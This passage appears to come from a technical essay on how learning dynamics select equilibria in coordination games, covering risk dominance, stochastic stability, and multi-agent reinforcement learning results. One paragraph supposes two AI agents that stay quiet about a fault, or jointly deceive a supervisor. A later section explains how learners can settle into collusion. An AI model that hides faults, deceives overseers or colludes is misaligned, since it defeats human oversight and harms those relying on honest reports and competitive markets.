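The left side is what a player loses by leaving the A equilibrium alone, and the right side is the same loss at B. If a player expects the other to choose A with probability p, then A is the better choice when p is above

p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

A is risk-dominant exactly when this boundary is below one half.

The two criteria can disagree. Consider a harsher version of the earlier stag hunt, in which a lone stag hunter gets 0, so that a = 4, b = 0 and c = d = 3. Hunting stag together pays more, 4 against 3. But a − c is 1 and d − b is 3, so hare is risk-dominant, and the boundary is at 3/4. If x is the share of stag hunters in a population, the replicator equation becomes

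dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3).

A population that starts with 76 per cent stag hunters ends up all hunting stag, while one that starts with 74 per cent ends up all hunting hare. If every starting share were equally likely, three quarters of runs would end with everyone hunting hare.

Payoff dominance depends only on a and d, but the boundary also depends on b and c, which nobody receives once the players have settled. The boundary would rise to 90 per cent if a lone stag hunter lost 6 points, and fall to a third if the hunter earned 2.5, which would make stag risk-dominant. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, found a similar effect in a grid game. When they made the stag run away from the agents, the agents never learned to hunt it, because two agents exploring at random were unlikely to step on it at the same time.

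### Why the cautious option attracts most starting points

Untrained learners act roughly at random. Against a partner who picks each option half the time, stag yields 2 on average and hare yields 3. Each learner therefore shifts towards hare, which makes stag an even worse choice for the other. In general, an option that gives a moderate reward whatever others do looks good before anyone has learned to coordinate, and learners may stop trying to coordinate before they could succeed.

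This tendency can make training more repeatable. If all runs start near an even mixture and the boundary is at 75 per cent, random variation will seldom push a run across the boundary, so nearly every run ends in the same outcome, even if it is the worse one.

The "safe" option in game theory protects the player's own payoff, whether or not it makes an AI system safe. Suppose two AI agents check a piece of work and are rewarded for reporting a fault only if both report it, while keeping quiet always earns a small reward. Keeping quiet is the safe option, though a human supervisor would want them to report the fault. But if the risky option is a plan to deceive the supervisor that fails unless both agents join in, the supervisor would also want them to choose the safe option.

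With two separate learners, the starting point is a pair of probabilities. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that if one is above the boundary and the other below it, the result depends on the learning rule. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) describes an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which the outcome similarly depends on which player changes strategy first.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* that policy gradient learners with random starts find the stag equilibrium with probability at most 1 − p*². This is the chance that at least one learner's starting probability is at or above the boundary p*. For the hunt above, the limit is 7/16, or 44 per cent, but the true figure is lower. If each learner takes small gradient steps on its own probability of hunting stag, the pair reaches stag only when the two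 starting probabilities add up to more than 1.5, which happens in one case out of eight.

### Experiments with reinforcement learners

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), Wang, Beliaev and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-learners, which use a neural network to estimate the reward of each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. Each learner received a reward of 2 if both hunted, 1 whenever it foraged, and a penalty that varied between games if it hunted alone. Wang and colleagues ran each game 1,024 times with different random initialisations.

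| Payoff for hunting alone | Boundary | Runs that ended in joint hunting |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 25.4% |
| −6 | 87.5% | 8.6% |
| −10 | 91.7% | 0.0% |

In the mildest game, the same algorithm and rewards led about a quarter of pairs to hunt and the rest to forage. In the harshest game, chance made no difference to the outcome. Wang and colleagues also tried a game in which joint hunting was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, with a boundary at 33 per cent. Only 56.8 per cent of pairs learned to hunt together, so risk dominance does not guarantee that outcome.

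Exploration probably contributed to the poor results in the riskier games. At first, each learner chose at random 30 per cent of the time, so even a partner that favoured hunting would forage 15 per cent of the time. Hunting with such a partner gives an average reward of 1.4 when the penalty is mildest, which is more than foraging gives. With the harsher penalties, the average reward is 0.8 and 0.2, so foraging is better until exploration declines.

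A burst of exploration can also undo coordination between learners. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) analyses two learners near a payoff-dominant equilibrium that is not risk-dominant. If either learner's exploration rises above a critical level, both drift to a nearly even mixture of actions, which lies in the basin of the risk-dominant equilibrium. When exploration falls back to zero, they settle at the risk-dominant equilibrium and do not return to the payoff-dominant one.

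Tang and colleagues found the same effect of risk with the policy gradient method PPO. In their game, each player received 4 if both hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hare. If only one hunted stag, the hare hunter received 3 and the stag hunter received between −5 and −100, depending on the setting. Their theorem limits the chance of reaching joint stag to 27 per cent at −5 and 2 per cent at −100. Across ten seeds per setting, the learners rarely reached joint stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

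Some learners do reach the risky outcome reliably. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), all the standard methods learned to catch the stag in a grid version of the stag hunt, and only a method designed to avoid risk learned to gather plants. When their partners failed to coordinate, the stag hunters did badly because they kept hunting alone and the stag often caught them.

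### Ways to reach the better outcome

Wang and colleagues let each learner give 10 points of its own reward to the other. They proved that gifts disappear at equilibrium and create no new equilibria, because giving never benefits the giver within a single round. But gifts early in training can offset the risk of hunting. With gifts, the share of pairs that learned to hunt together rose from 8.6 to 21.4 per cent in the middle game and from zero to 19.0 per cent in the harshest. In the mildest game it fell from 25.4 to 22.0 per cent, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder.

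Peysakhovich and Lerer changed what the agents cared about. A *prosocial* agent in their experiments gives equal weight to its own reward and its partner's. In the hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3, such an agent values any mismatch at 1.5, the average of 0 and 3. Its boundary is therefore

(3 − 1.5) / ((4 − 1.5) + (3 − 1.5)) = 0.375.

A prosocial agent will hunt stag if its partner picks each option half the time. As it does so more reliably, a selfish partner may come to prefer stag too. In simple two-player stag hunts, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

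The benefit depended on the game. When five agents were connected only through a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved coordination. When all five interacted with one another, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a group project whose success depended on the lowest effort any agent made, the agents coordinated poorly even when all of them were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that others can exploit a prosocial agent in games that are not stag hunts.

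Another approach makes each learner account for its partner's learning. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, added a term to the policy gradient that estimates how an agent's current behaviour will affect its partner's next updates. Over 100 seeds of a stag hunt, the share of runs that reached stag rose from 27 to 42 per cent. On a grid of 441 starting points, the share that led to stag rose from 27.0 to 42.6 per cent, and every point that had led to stag before still did. A term for the agent's own future learning had no effect. The gains hardly carried over to neural networks. In a cooking game that required close coordination, the median score was zero with every version of the method.

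Tang and colleagues varied the rewards and kept the learning rule the same. They trained separate pairs on random payoffs, tested the resulting strategies in the original game, and kept the best. If each payoff is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance that at least one of N pairs learns to hunt stag together is at least 1 − 0.6^N, or 99.4 per cent for ten pairs. The chosen pair can then train on the original payoffs and keep hunting stag together, because joint stag is a strict equilibrium there. The method also found cooperative strategies in more complex games where standard training usually failed. However, someone must decide which outcome is best, which is harder for values than for scores in a game.

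### When there are more than two options

With two options, many learning rules have the same basins of attraction. *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* (Golman and Page, 2009) compares the replicator equation with best-response learning, in which a small part of the population is always switching to the option with the highest current payoff. In a symmetric two-option game, both rules increase the share of the option with the higher payoff, so they differ only in speed.

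Extra options can break this agreement, even if nobody uses them in the end. Golman and Page add two to the stag hunt, a predator and a naive cooperator on which the predator feeds. The payoffs below come from one game in their family:

| | Against hare | Against stag | Against predator | Against naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Predator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
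| Naive | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

If hare and stag were the only options, stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and it would pay more than hare whenever over 10 per cent of the population hunted stag. If each of the four options instead starts with a quarter of the population, predators initially earn 25 on average, stag hunters 3.5 and hare hunters 2. Under best-response learning, everyone who switches at first becomes a predator, and the other three groups shrink in proportion. By the time predators earn no more than hare hunters, only 2 per cent of the population is naive and 2 per cent hunts stag. Stag then pays 1.2 and hare pays 2, so the population moves to hare and stays there.

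The replicator equation leads to stag from the same start. An option's share grows if its payoff is above the average, and in that average the predators' gains exactly cancel the naive cooperators' losses. Stag hunters earn 3.5 against an average of about 1.4, so their share grows from the beginning until everyone hunts stag.

Golman and Page prove that as the payoffs in this family become more extreme, the two rules lead to different equilibria from almost every starting point. They prove the same for a family of games with three options, where best-response learning is the rule that finds the better equilibrium. They acknowledge that these three-option games are unlikely to arise in the real world. In a more ordinary three-option game from experiments with people, the two rules disagree about only a small fraction of starting points.

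Still, the result limits what we can infer from comparing two final behaviours. The natural policy gradient follows the replicator equation on average, while Q-learners, which mostly choose the action with the highest estimated value, are closer to best-response learning. A developer who switched between such methods could change the outcome without changing the rewards. A language model also has very many possible answers, and some that vanish early in training could affect which others survive.

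When learners keep making occasional random choices, the learning rule can affect which outcome they settle on, even with only two options. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested two rules in a two-stage stag hunt. Learners settled on hare under a rule that usually picks the better reply, with noise that gradually vanishes. They settled on stag when the rule was designed to find outcomes that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off.

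### Learners with different attitudes to risk

So far, the learners have compared options by their average payoff. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, instead have them value an uncertain payoff R at

(1/β) log E[e^(βR)].

A positive β gives more weight to good results and a negative β to bad ones, while β = 0 gives the ordinary average. For example, an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 2 to a neutral learner, about 3.3 to a risk-seeking learner with β = 1, and about 0.7 to a risk-averse learner with β = −1. For the hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3, their formula puts the boundary at

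(e^(3β) − 1) / (e^(4β) − 1).

| Attitude to risk | Boundary for hunting stag |
|---|---|
| β = −1 | 97% |
| β = 0 | 75% |
| β = 0.5 | 54% |
| β = 1 | 36% |

Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang study large populations whose members revise their choices one at a time and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are rare, the population spends nearly all its time at one equilibrium. If members choose the best reply whenever they don't make a mistake, that equilibrium is stag when β is above about 0.61 and hare when β is below it. The boundary crosses one half at this value of β.

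Attitudes to risk make no difference when one equilibrium is *super-dominant*. This means that its option has at least as high a payoff as the other option both when the players match and in the worst case, and a higher payoff in at least one of the two. With a = 4, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 2, matching on A gives 4 and matching on B gives 2, while the worst payoff is 1 for A and 0 for B. The population then selects A for every value of β. The result also holds if mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer than those that lose less, and if the players come from two populations with different attitudes to risk.

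Risk aversion has the same effect in experiments with reinforcement learners. In a grid stag hunt in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the least risk-averse learners settled on stag and earned a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and earned about 20. But when a partner began to behave erratically, the stag hunters lost much of their return and the hare hunters kept most of theirs.

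A population can also split because its members differ in their attitudes to risk, even if they all agree on which outcome is best. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2. Thirty per cent of the agents are risk-seeking and prefer A once more than 2 per cent of the population plays it. The other 70 per cent are risk-averse and prefer A only when more than 88 per cent play it. If the risk-seeking agents play A and the rest play B, 30 per cent of the population plays A, so neither group wants to switch.

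The average payoff in this split is 1.97, slightly less than the 2 that everyone would get by playing B and less than half of the 4 that everyone would get by playing A. Every agent would be better off if all played A, even given its own attitude to risk. For some combinations of attitudes and group sizes, the population spends nearly all its time in such a split when mistakes are rare. This is more of a concern for groups of separately trained systems than for identical copies of one model, which would normally share an attitude to risk.

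A planner can move the population to A by making some agents more risk-seeking, but must change enough agents by a large enough amount. A few extremely bold agents add only their own small share to the players of A, which may leave the cautious majority below its boundary. A very small change to nearly everyone may leave that boundary too high. In large populations, changing existing agents takes fewer interventions than adding new risk-seeking ones.

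## Stochastic stability

If a run never stops making occasional random choices, it will cross between basins many times, and the share of time it spends in each will eventually be the same wherever it started. This is the strongest argument against the claim that different starting points cause lasting divergence.

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob (1993) made the argument precise in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*. Their example is a dormitory where ten students each use one of two kinds of computer. When two students meet, each gains 2 if both have the better kind, 1 if both have the worse kind, and nothing if their computers don't match. If z students have the better kind, each of them gains 2(z − 1)/9 on average from meeting the other nine, and each of the rest gains (9 − z)/9. With four users of the better kind, these averages are 0.67 and 0.56,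 so students switch to the better kind until everyone has it. With three users, the averages are 0.44 and 0.67, and everyone ends up with the worse kind.

Now suppose that in each period all the students choose the computer whose users did better, except that each student departs from that choice, or mutates, with a small probability ε. Four simultaneous mutations are enough to switch the dormitory from the worse computer to the better one, but switching it back takes seven. For small ε, the chance of four or more mutations is about 210ε⁴ and the chance of seven or more is about 120ε⁷. Lowering the mutation rate makes both switches rarer, but the switch to the worse computer becomes rare much faster.

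| Mutation rate | Chance per period of jumping to the better basin | Chance per period of jumping to the worse basin | Long-run share of time in the better basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 0.09% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.0009% | 99.93% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.000008% | 99.99% |

The number of students with the better computer is a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current one. Mutations let this chain get from any state to any other. A finite chain with that property has exactly one *stationary distribution*, a set of probabilities q that satisfies q = qP, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities. Wherever the chain starts, the share of time it spends in each state approaches that state's probability in q. Without mutations, any mixture of the two equilibria satisfies the same equation, and the starting point determines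 which equilibrium the dormitory reaches.

A state is *stochastically stable* if its long-run share stays above zero as the mutation rate goes to zero. In the dormitory, only the state in which everyone has the better computer is stochastically stable.

### Why the risk-dominant outcome wins

Take any symmetric game with two options, A and B, in which A is the better choice once more than a share p* of the population plays it. A population of N players needs about p*N mutations to move from B to A, and about (1 − p*)N to move from A to B. When A is risk-dominant, p* is below one half, so leaving A takes more mutations than leaving B. Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved that in a large enough population the risk-dominant equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one. The result holds for any adjustment rule, fast or slow, that increases the share of whichever option currently earns more.

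In the dormitory the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the better one, but this is not always so. Suppose 20 hunters have the stag hunt payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3. If z of them hunt stag, each stag hunter's average payoff is 4(z − 1)/19, while a hare hunter's is always 3. With 16 stag hunters the stag average is 3.16, and with 15 it is 2.95. It therefore takes only 5 mutations to leave the stag equilibrium but 16 to leave the hare equilibrium. At a mutation rate of 10 per cent, the hunters would spend less than one period in 100 billion in the stag basin. Here noise leads repeated runs to the same outcome, but it is the one with the lower payoff for everyone.

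Noise can also remove the influence of the starting point without making runs agree. If the two computers were equally good, leaving either equilibrium would take the same number of mutations, so both would be stochastically stable and the dormitory would spend half its time with each. After a very long time, two such dormitories would be using different computers about half the time. A language model rewarded for agreeing with itself is in a similar position, because every answer earns the same reward once the model always gives it. Constant noise would let such a model move between answers, but would give no reason to expect two runs to stop on the same one.

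### Counting mutations along trees

With more than two equilibria, the process can travel from one to another through a third. Kandori, Mailath and Rob dealt with this by a method that the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell had developed for processes with small noise. Suppose a population has three possible conventions, and the numbers of mutations needed to move between them are as follows:

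| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 4 | 10 |
| From B | 3 | – | 8 |
| From C | 9 | 5 | – |

A *tree* rooted at A gives B and C one outgoing arrow each, arranged so that following the arrows always leads to A. There are three such trees. The tree with arrows B→A and C→A requires 3 + 9 = 12 mutations, the one with B→C and C→A requires 17, and the one with C→B and B→A requires 8. The minimum for a tree rooted at A is therefore 8, compared with 9 for B and 12 for C. A has the lowest minimum, so it is the stochastically stable convention.

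The method works because a state's long-run share is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted at it. Each tree contributes the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows, so a tree that requires 8 mutations contributes a term of order ε⁸. When ε is small, the tree that requires the fewest mutations outweighs the rest in each sum, so the shares of A, B and C are of order ε⁸, ε⁹ and ε¹² before rescaling.

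Convention C is the hardest of the three to leave, because leaving it takes at least five mutations, compared with four for A and three for B. But reaching C takes at least eight. A population that started at C might stay there for a very long time, even though it would spend almost none of its time there in the long run.

The tree method can also use *resistances*, which need not be whole numbers, in place of mutation counts. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (Jaleel and Shamma, 2018) gives the general condition that every transition made possible by noise must have a resistance R ≥ 0 such that the transition's probability shrinks in proportion to ε^R.

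Dean Foster and Peyton Young had introduced stochastic stability in 1990. They studied a population that follows the replicator equation while small random shocks keep disturbing it, like a ball in a landscape that keeps shaking. For the same stag hunt, with shocks of equal strength everywhere, the ridge between the two valleys is 0.176 above the hare valley but only 0.009 above the stag valley. When the shocks are weak, the ball therefore spends nearly all its time in the hare valley.

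*Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (Van Damme and Weibull, 2000) describes Young's 1993 model, which lets the two sides of a game have different payoffs. In each round, one player from each of several populations takes part. Each player looks at a random sample of recent rounds and usually plays the best reply to what the others did in that sample, but occasionally makes a mistake. The state of the process is the full record of the last m rounds. Young proved that in a game with two players, two options and one risk-dominant equilibrium, only that equilibrium is stochastically stable.

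Suppose that matching on A gives player 1 five points and player 2 one point, matching on B gives each of them two, and a mismatch gives neither any. If each player samples 21 rounds, player 2 becomes willing to abandon A after seven mistakes by player 1, and player 1 becomes willing to abandon B after six mistakes by player 2. The A equilibrium takes one more mistake to upset, so it is the stochastically stable one.

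### Mutation rates that vary with the state

Counting mutations identifies the stochastically stable states only if mutations are about equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman argued in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996) that there is little reason to assume this. Economists usually interpret mutations as experiments, and people surely experiment less when they are doing well or have a lot of experience. If mutations are errors instead, people probably make more of them in complicated situations.

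Bergin and Lipman illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each get 8 if both choose option 1 and 6 if both choose option 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose option 1 gets nothing and the other gets 4. In a large population, about 40 per cent of players must mutate to upset the equilibrium on option 1, and about 60 per cent to upset the one on option 2. With a constant mutation rate, the population therefore settles on option 2, although players would get more if they all chose option 1.

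But players who all choose option 1 already earn the highest payoff in the game, so they have little to gain from experimenting. Suppose the mutation rate is ε in the basin of option 2 and ε^α in the basin of option 1. With N players, the chance of leaving option 1 is then of order ε^(0.4αN), compared with ε^(0.6N) for option 2. If α is above 1.5, option 1 is harder to leave and prevails in the long run, because its basin, though smaller, is what Bergin and Lipman call "deeper". When ε is 1 per cent, α = 1.5 means a mutation rate of 0.1 per cent in the basin of option 1.

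Their theorem is much more general. For any learning process with finitely many states, and any stationary distribution it has without mutations, there are arbitrarily small mutation rates that bring the long-run shares arbitrarily close to that distribution. With suitable rates, any strict equilibrium can therefore be the long-run outcome, and so can any mixture of strict equilibria. The theorem holds for almost any account of what a mutation does, requiring only that mutations can eventually carry the process between any two states, that their effect fades smoothly as the rates go to zero, and that the rate in a state affects only mutations in that state.

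The reversal in the limit occurs only if the mutation rates shrink at different speeds. If the rate in one state is always a tenth of the rate in another, the same equilibrium is selected as when the rates are equal. But training uses a particular amount of exploration, and at that level unequal rates can still change which equilibrium is more common. For example, if the 20 hunters had a mutation rate of 10 per cent in the hare basin and below about 0.05 per cent in the stag basin, they would spend most of their time hunting stag, whatever happened in the limit.

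Van Damme and Weibull replied that the limit result survives if mutations are mistakes that people can avoid at a cost. In their model, a player chooses a mistake probability ε and pays δ·v(ε) for the effort of keeping it that low, where v rises without bound as ε approaches zero. The player tries harder when a mistake would lose more. One simple cost function is v(ε) = ε − ln ε, for which the best choice is

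ε = δ / (δ + L),

where L is the expected loss from a mistake. A stag hunter who switches to hare in the stag equilibrium loses 1, and a hare hunter who switches to stag in the hare equilibrium loses 3. If δ is 0.01, the mistake rates are 0.99 per cent and 0.33 per cent. As δ shrinks, both go to zero but their ratio approaches 3, so the number of mutations still determines the long-run outcome.

The result survives in symmetric games with two options because a player who departs alone loses more at the risk-dominant equilibrium than at the other. People will therefore be more careful there, which makes its basin deeper as well as larger.

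Asymmetric games need two further conditions. One player's mistakes must not become vanishingly rare compared with another's, and a given increase in the stakes must not make a player's mistakes vanishingly rarer. Without these conditions, a game need not have a unique stochastically stable equilibrium. An example is the game with payoffs of 5 and 1 for A and 2 each for B. Player 2 loses only 1 by departing from A, while every other departure from an equilibrium loses at least 2. Van Damme and Weibull construct a cost function for which mistakes that lose 1 are sometimes far more common than mistakes that lose 2. Player 2 then departs from A by mistake so often that play can move to B.

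The reply is convincing for mistakes but does not cover experiments. Van Damme and Weibull develop the idea that players take care to avoid costly errors. They leave open the case of players who stop looking for something better when they are content, which looks more like reinforcement learning.

### Exploration that depends on the policy

Some reinforcement learners have a constant mutation rate. A Q-learner that picks a random action 5 per cent of the time, whatever it has learned, fits the original assumption fairly well. A softmax policy has no separate mutation rate, since it explores only by sampling its less probable options. Its exploration therefore falls as it puts more probability on one option, and the rate depends on which behaviour it has settled on and how long it has followed that behaviour.

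Bergin and Lipman mention a result by the economist Lawrence Blume that comes close to this case. If the mutation rate in a state falls quickly enough with each visit, the states that the process happens to visit often early on become much harder to leave, and several long-run outcomes are possible. An ordinary softmax learner that keeps drawing one action behaves similarly, since the probability of the alternatives falls like 1/n after n draws. Two runs at different equilibria would each explore least in the states they visit most. And since the rate keeps changing, there is no fixed Markov chain whose unique stationary distribution would bring the two runs to the same long-run behavior.

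The self-agreement reward shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model has two answers to a question and takes a majority vote among nine samples. The minority answer wins only if it comes up at least five times. If the model gives that answer 10 per cent of the time, it wins about one vote in 1,100. Once training has reduced its share to 1 per cent, it wins about one vote in 80 million. Even a win moves the policy by only one training step, so the minority answer would need a series of wins to take over. The same calculation applies if the other answer leads, so training deepens whichever basin a run enters first.

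A developer can prevent this by permanently keeping some randomness in the policy, for instance by rewarding varied behaviour. Game theorists have studied one such rule, called *log-linear learning*. One randomly chosen player at a time picks a new action, with probabilities proportional to e^(U/T), where U is the action's payoff against what the others are doing and T is a fixed temperature. The mutation rate, which is the probability that a player departs from the best action, then depends strongly on the state. A departure that loses L in payoff has a probability of order ε^L, where ε = e^(−1/T), so as T is set closer to zero, departures with larger losses become vanishingly rare compared with those with smaller losses.

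Log-linear learning seems to have the kind of dependence Bergin and Lipman warned about, but its form is known, and for many games the long-run outcome can be calculated exactly. In a *potential game*, a single function φ, the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone switches action. The long-run share of each combination of actions under log-linear learning is then proportional to e^(φ/T). In the two-player stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3, the potential is 1 when both hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. At T = 1, the players both hunt hare 81 per cent of the time and both hunt stag 11 per cent of the time. At T = 0.5, these shares are 98 and 2 per cent. As T goes to zero, the share of time they both hunt hare approaches 100 per cent, the same outcome as with constant mutations.

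Jaleel and Shamma point out that Metropolis learning, a rule that needs much less information, leads to the same long-run shares. The chosen player draws one alternative at random, switches if its payoff is at least as high, and otherwise switches with probability e^(−L/T), where L is the payoff the player would lose. In a game about placing sensors, the two rules took noticeably different routes to the same stochastically stable states. Two training methods could likewise share a long-run prediction but produce different behaviour by the time training stops.

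### Selection results for learning algorithms

In most reinforcement learning tasks, an action also affects which situation comes next. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* extends the theory to such tasks by splitting the learner into a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the total future reward of each combination of actions in each situation. The actor treats these estimates as the payoffs of a one-round game and applies a known learning rule. The estimates change as the actors learn, but they eventually settle. The paper proves that the whole system then has the same kind of stochastically stable outcome as the learning rule has in a one-round game.

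This is why log-linear learning led to hare in the paper's two-stage stag hunt, while a rule that gives each agent a mood led to stag. Under that rule, a content agent rarely experiments, while a discontented one acts at random. After a change, an agent with reward r (on a scale from 0 to 1) becomes content with probability ε^(1−r). With ε = 0.01, that is 63 per cent for a reward of 0.9 but only 4 per cent for a reward of 0.3. Agents therefore leave low-reward outcomes quickly and stay with high-reward ones. This turns Bergin and Lipman's objection into a design tool, because the designer can choose the long-run outcome by choosing how experimentation depends on reward.

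The guarantee requires a task with a fixed number of stages, agents that see one another's actions, and noise that can move the learning rule from any state to any other, with well-defined resistances. Log-linear learning also requires the task to be a potential game at every stage, and the rule with moods requires every group of agents to be affected by the rest. The theorem covers only the limit and doesn't give the rate at which learning approaches it.

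Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse exploration that falls with payoff more directly. Their players hold beliefs about one another's policies and play a slightly randomised best reply to those beliefs. Learning takes place in long epochs, during which nobody changes policy. At the end of an epoch, a player may test whether its beliefs fit what it observed. If they don't, the player draws new beliefs at random. If they do, the player still draws new beliefs with probability

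ξ^(f(V)),

where ξ is a small number, V is the total future payoff the player expects, and f is an increasing function. With ξ = 0.1 and f(V) = V, a player who expects 3 explores once in 1,000 tests, and a player who expects 4 explores once in 10,000.

Wang and Wu prove that the stochastically stable outcomes are approximate equilibria, and that among these they maximise the lowest f(V) of any player. If all players share the same f, learning therefore favours the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off player. This player is the most likely to explore, so an equilibrium lasts longer when its worst-off player is better off. If the players have different functions, learning can favour equilibria that are better for a player whose f gives lower values, because that player explores more.

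In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3, this rule would favour stag, because the worst-off player gets 4 when both hunt stag and 3 when both hunt hare. Risk dominance does not matter here because of the assumption that, whatever the players currently believe, some new belief for a single player would change that player's behaviour enough to make everyone's beliefs fail their tests. One exploration can therefore upset any equilibrium. The equilibria differ only in how likely that exploration is, whereas in the population of 20 hunters they differed in how many mutations it took to leave them.

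The result also assumes finitely many situations and actions, and beliefs on a fine enough grid. Every situation must be reachable from every other, and the players must be able to distinguish different policies by what they observe. The tests must be so reliable that false results are much rarer than exploration, and this may require very long epochs. Language model training is far from meeting these conditions, since the policy changes after every batch and the model never tests whether its habits still fit the evidence.

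An outcome that is good for the worst-off learner may be bad for other people. Wang and Wu apply the theorem to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, and give conditions under which every stochastically stable outcome is collusive. The firms must care enough about the future, remember enough past rounds and observe one another's output accurately enough. Under these conditions, even the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium, and if the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. Collusion is stable because it leaves no firm with much reason to explore, even though none of them has it as a goal.

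### Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, but a selection problem may still arise with Q-learners because they act on estimates of each action's reward, and those estimates can be out of date.

Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, studies simple learning algorithms of this kind in the limit where players stop experimenting after exploring enough. A formula relating the learning rate to the payoffs determines whether players learn to cooperate or defect. The results also apply when the players have different rules for experimenting.

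A simple calculation suggests why the learning rate matters. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 5. Two learners are cooperating, and each still has an estimate of 1 for defection from an earlier period when both defected. One of them defects once and gets 5. With a learning rate of 0.6, its estimate for defection rises to 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4, which is above 3, so it keeps defecting. With a learning rate of 0.2, the estimate rises only to 1.8, and the learner returns to cooperation. A slower learner therefore needs more experiments to leave cooperation, although other routes in and out of each state also affect the long-run result.

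The long-run outcome under "small noise" can depend on whether the learning rate or the exploration rate is small compared with the other. An earlier approach approximated Q-learning by a continuous process, which implicitly takes the learning rate to zero. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) instead keeps the learning rate positive and takes exploration to zero. In simulations with exploration reduced from 10 per cent to 0.001 per cent, cooperation appeared only when a payoff parameter g was at least 1.6, whereas the approximation had put the threshold near 1. Cutting the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 should have brought the simulations closer to the approximation, but it moved the threshold further away, to about 1.8.

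However, cooperation can last even while learners continue to explore. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) finds a way for this to happen among learners that remember the previous round. It compares the stability of constant defection with that of "win-stay, lose-shift", a forgiving strategy that repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

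A single model that trains against copies of itself is a simpler case, because one number can describe its state. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses a Q-learner that plays a copy of its current policy and tracks the estimated advantage of cooperating over defecting. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3, suppose the learner acts at random 10 per cent of the time. Against a copy that favours stag, the true advantage of stag is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8, and against one that favours hare it is 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8. Both habits are stable because each is the better response to itself. The learner switches habits only if chance errors push its estimate across zero, which is much closer to the stag value than to the hare value. The likelihood of a switch also depends on the size of those errors, which can differ between the two habits because the learner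 rarely samples its less favoured action.

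## How long a run stays where it is

The theorems on stochastic stability allow a process unlimited time, but a training run stops after a fixed number of steps. Whether it ever changes basin depends on how long the crossing takes. For the dormitory with two kinds of computer, Kandori, Mailath and Rob calculated the average waits at a mutation rate of 10 per cent:

| Students | Wait to leave the worse computer | Wait to leave the better computer |
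|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 periods | about 110,000 periods |
| 40 | about 54,000 periods | about 3.1 × 10^17 periods |

The dormitory will eventually spend nearly all its time with the better computer. But if a period is a day, 40 students who start with the worse one will keep it for about 150 years on average. The chance that they never leave it in the first 10,000 days, or about 27 years, is 83 per cent.

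The waits grow so fast because the mutations must all happen in the same period, and the number needed is a fixed share of the population. In a larger group, the share of students who mutate stays closer to its average of 10 per cent. Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, use a standard result for such rare events. The chance that a share a of N players mutate at once shrinks roughly like ρ^N, where

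ρ = (ε/a)^a × ((1 − ε)/(1 − a))^(1 − a)

and ε is the mutation rate. Leaving the worse computer takes about a third of the students, which gives ρ = 0.82, and leaving the better one takes about two thirds, which gives ρ = 0.39. Each extra student therefore makes the first wait about 1.2 times as long and the second about 2.5 times as long.

Sandholm and Pauzner conclude that when mutations are rare, a population will probably keep its first equilibrium unless the period of interest is more than exponentially long compared with the population size. In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) distinguish the long run, in which a population reaches an equilibrium that depends on where it started, from the "ultralong run", in which random shocks make the start irrelevant. A model that settles into a stable behaviour shortly before training ends has reached the long run but not the ultralong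 run.

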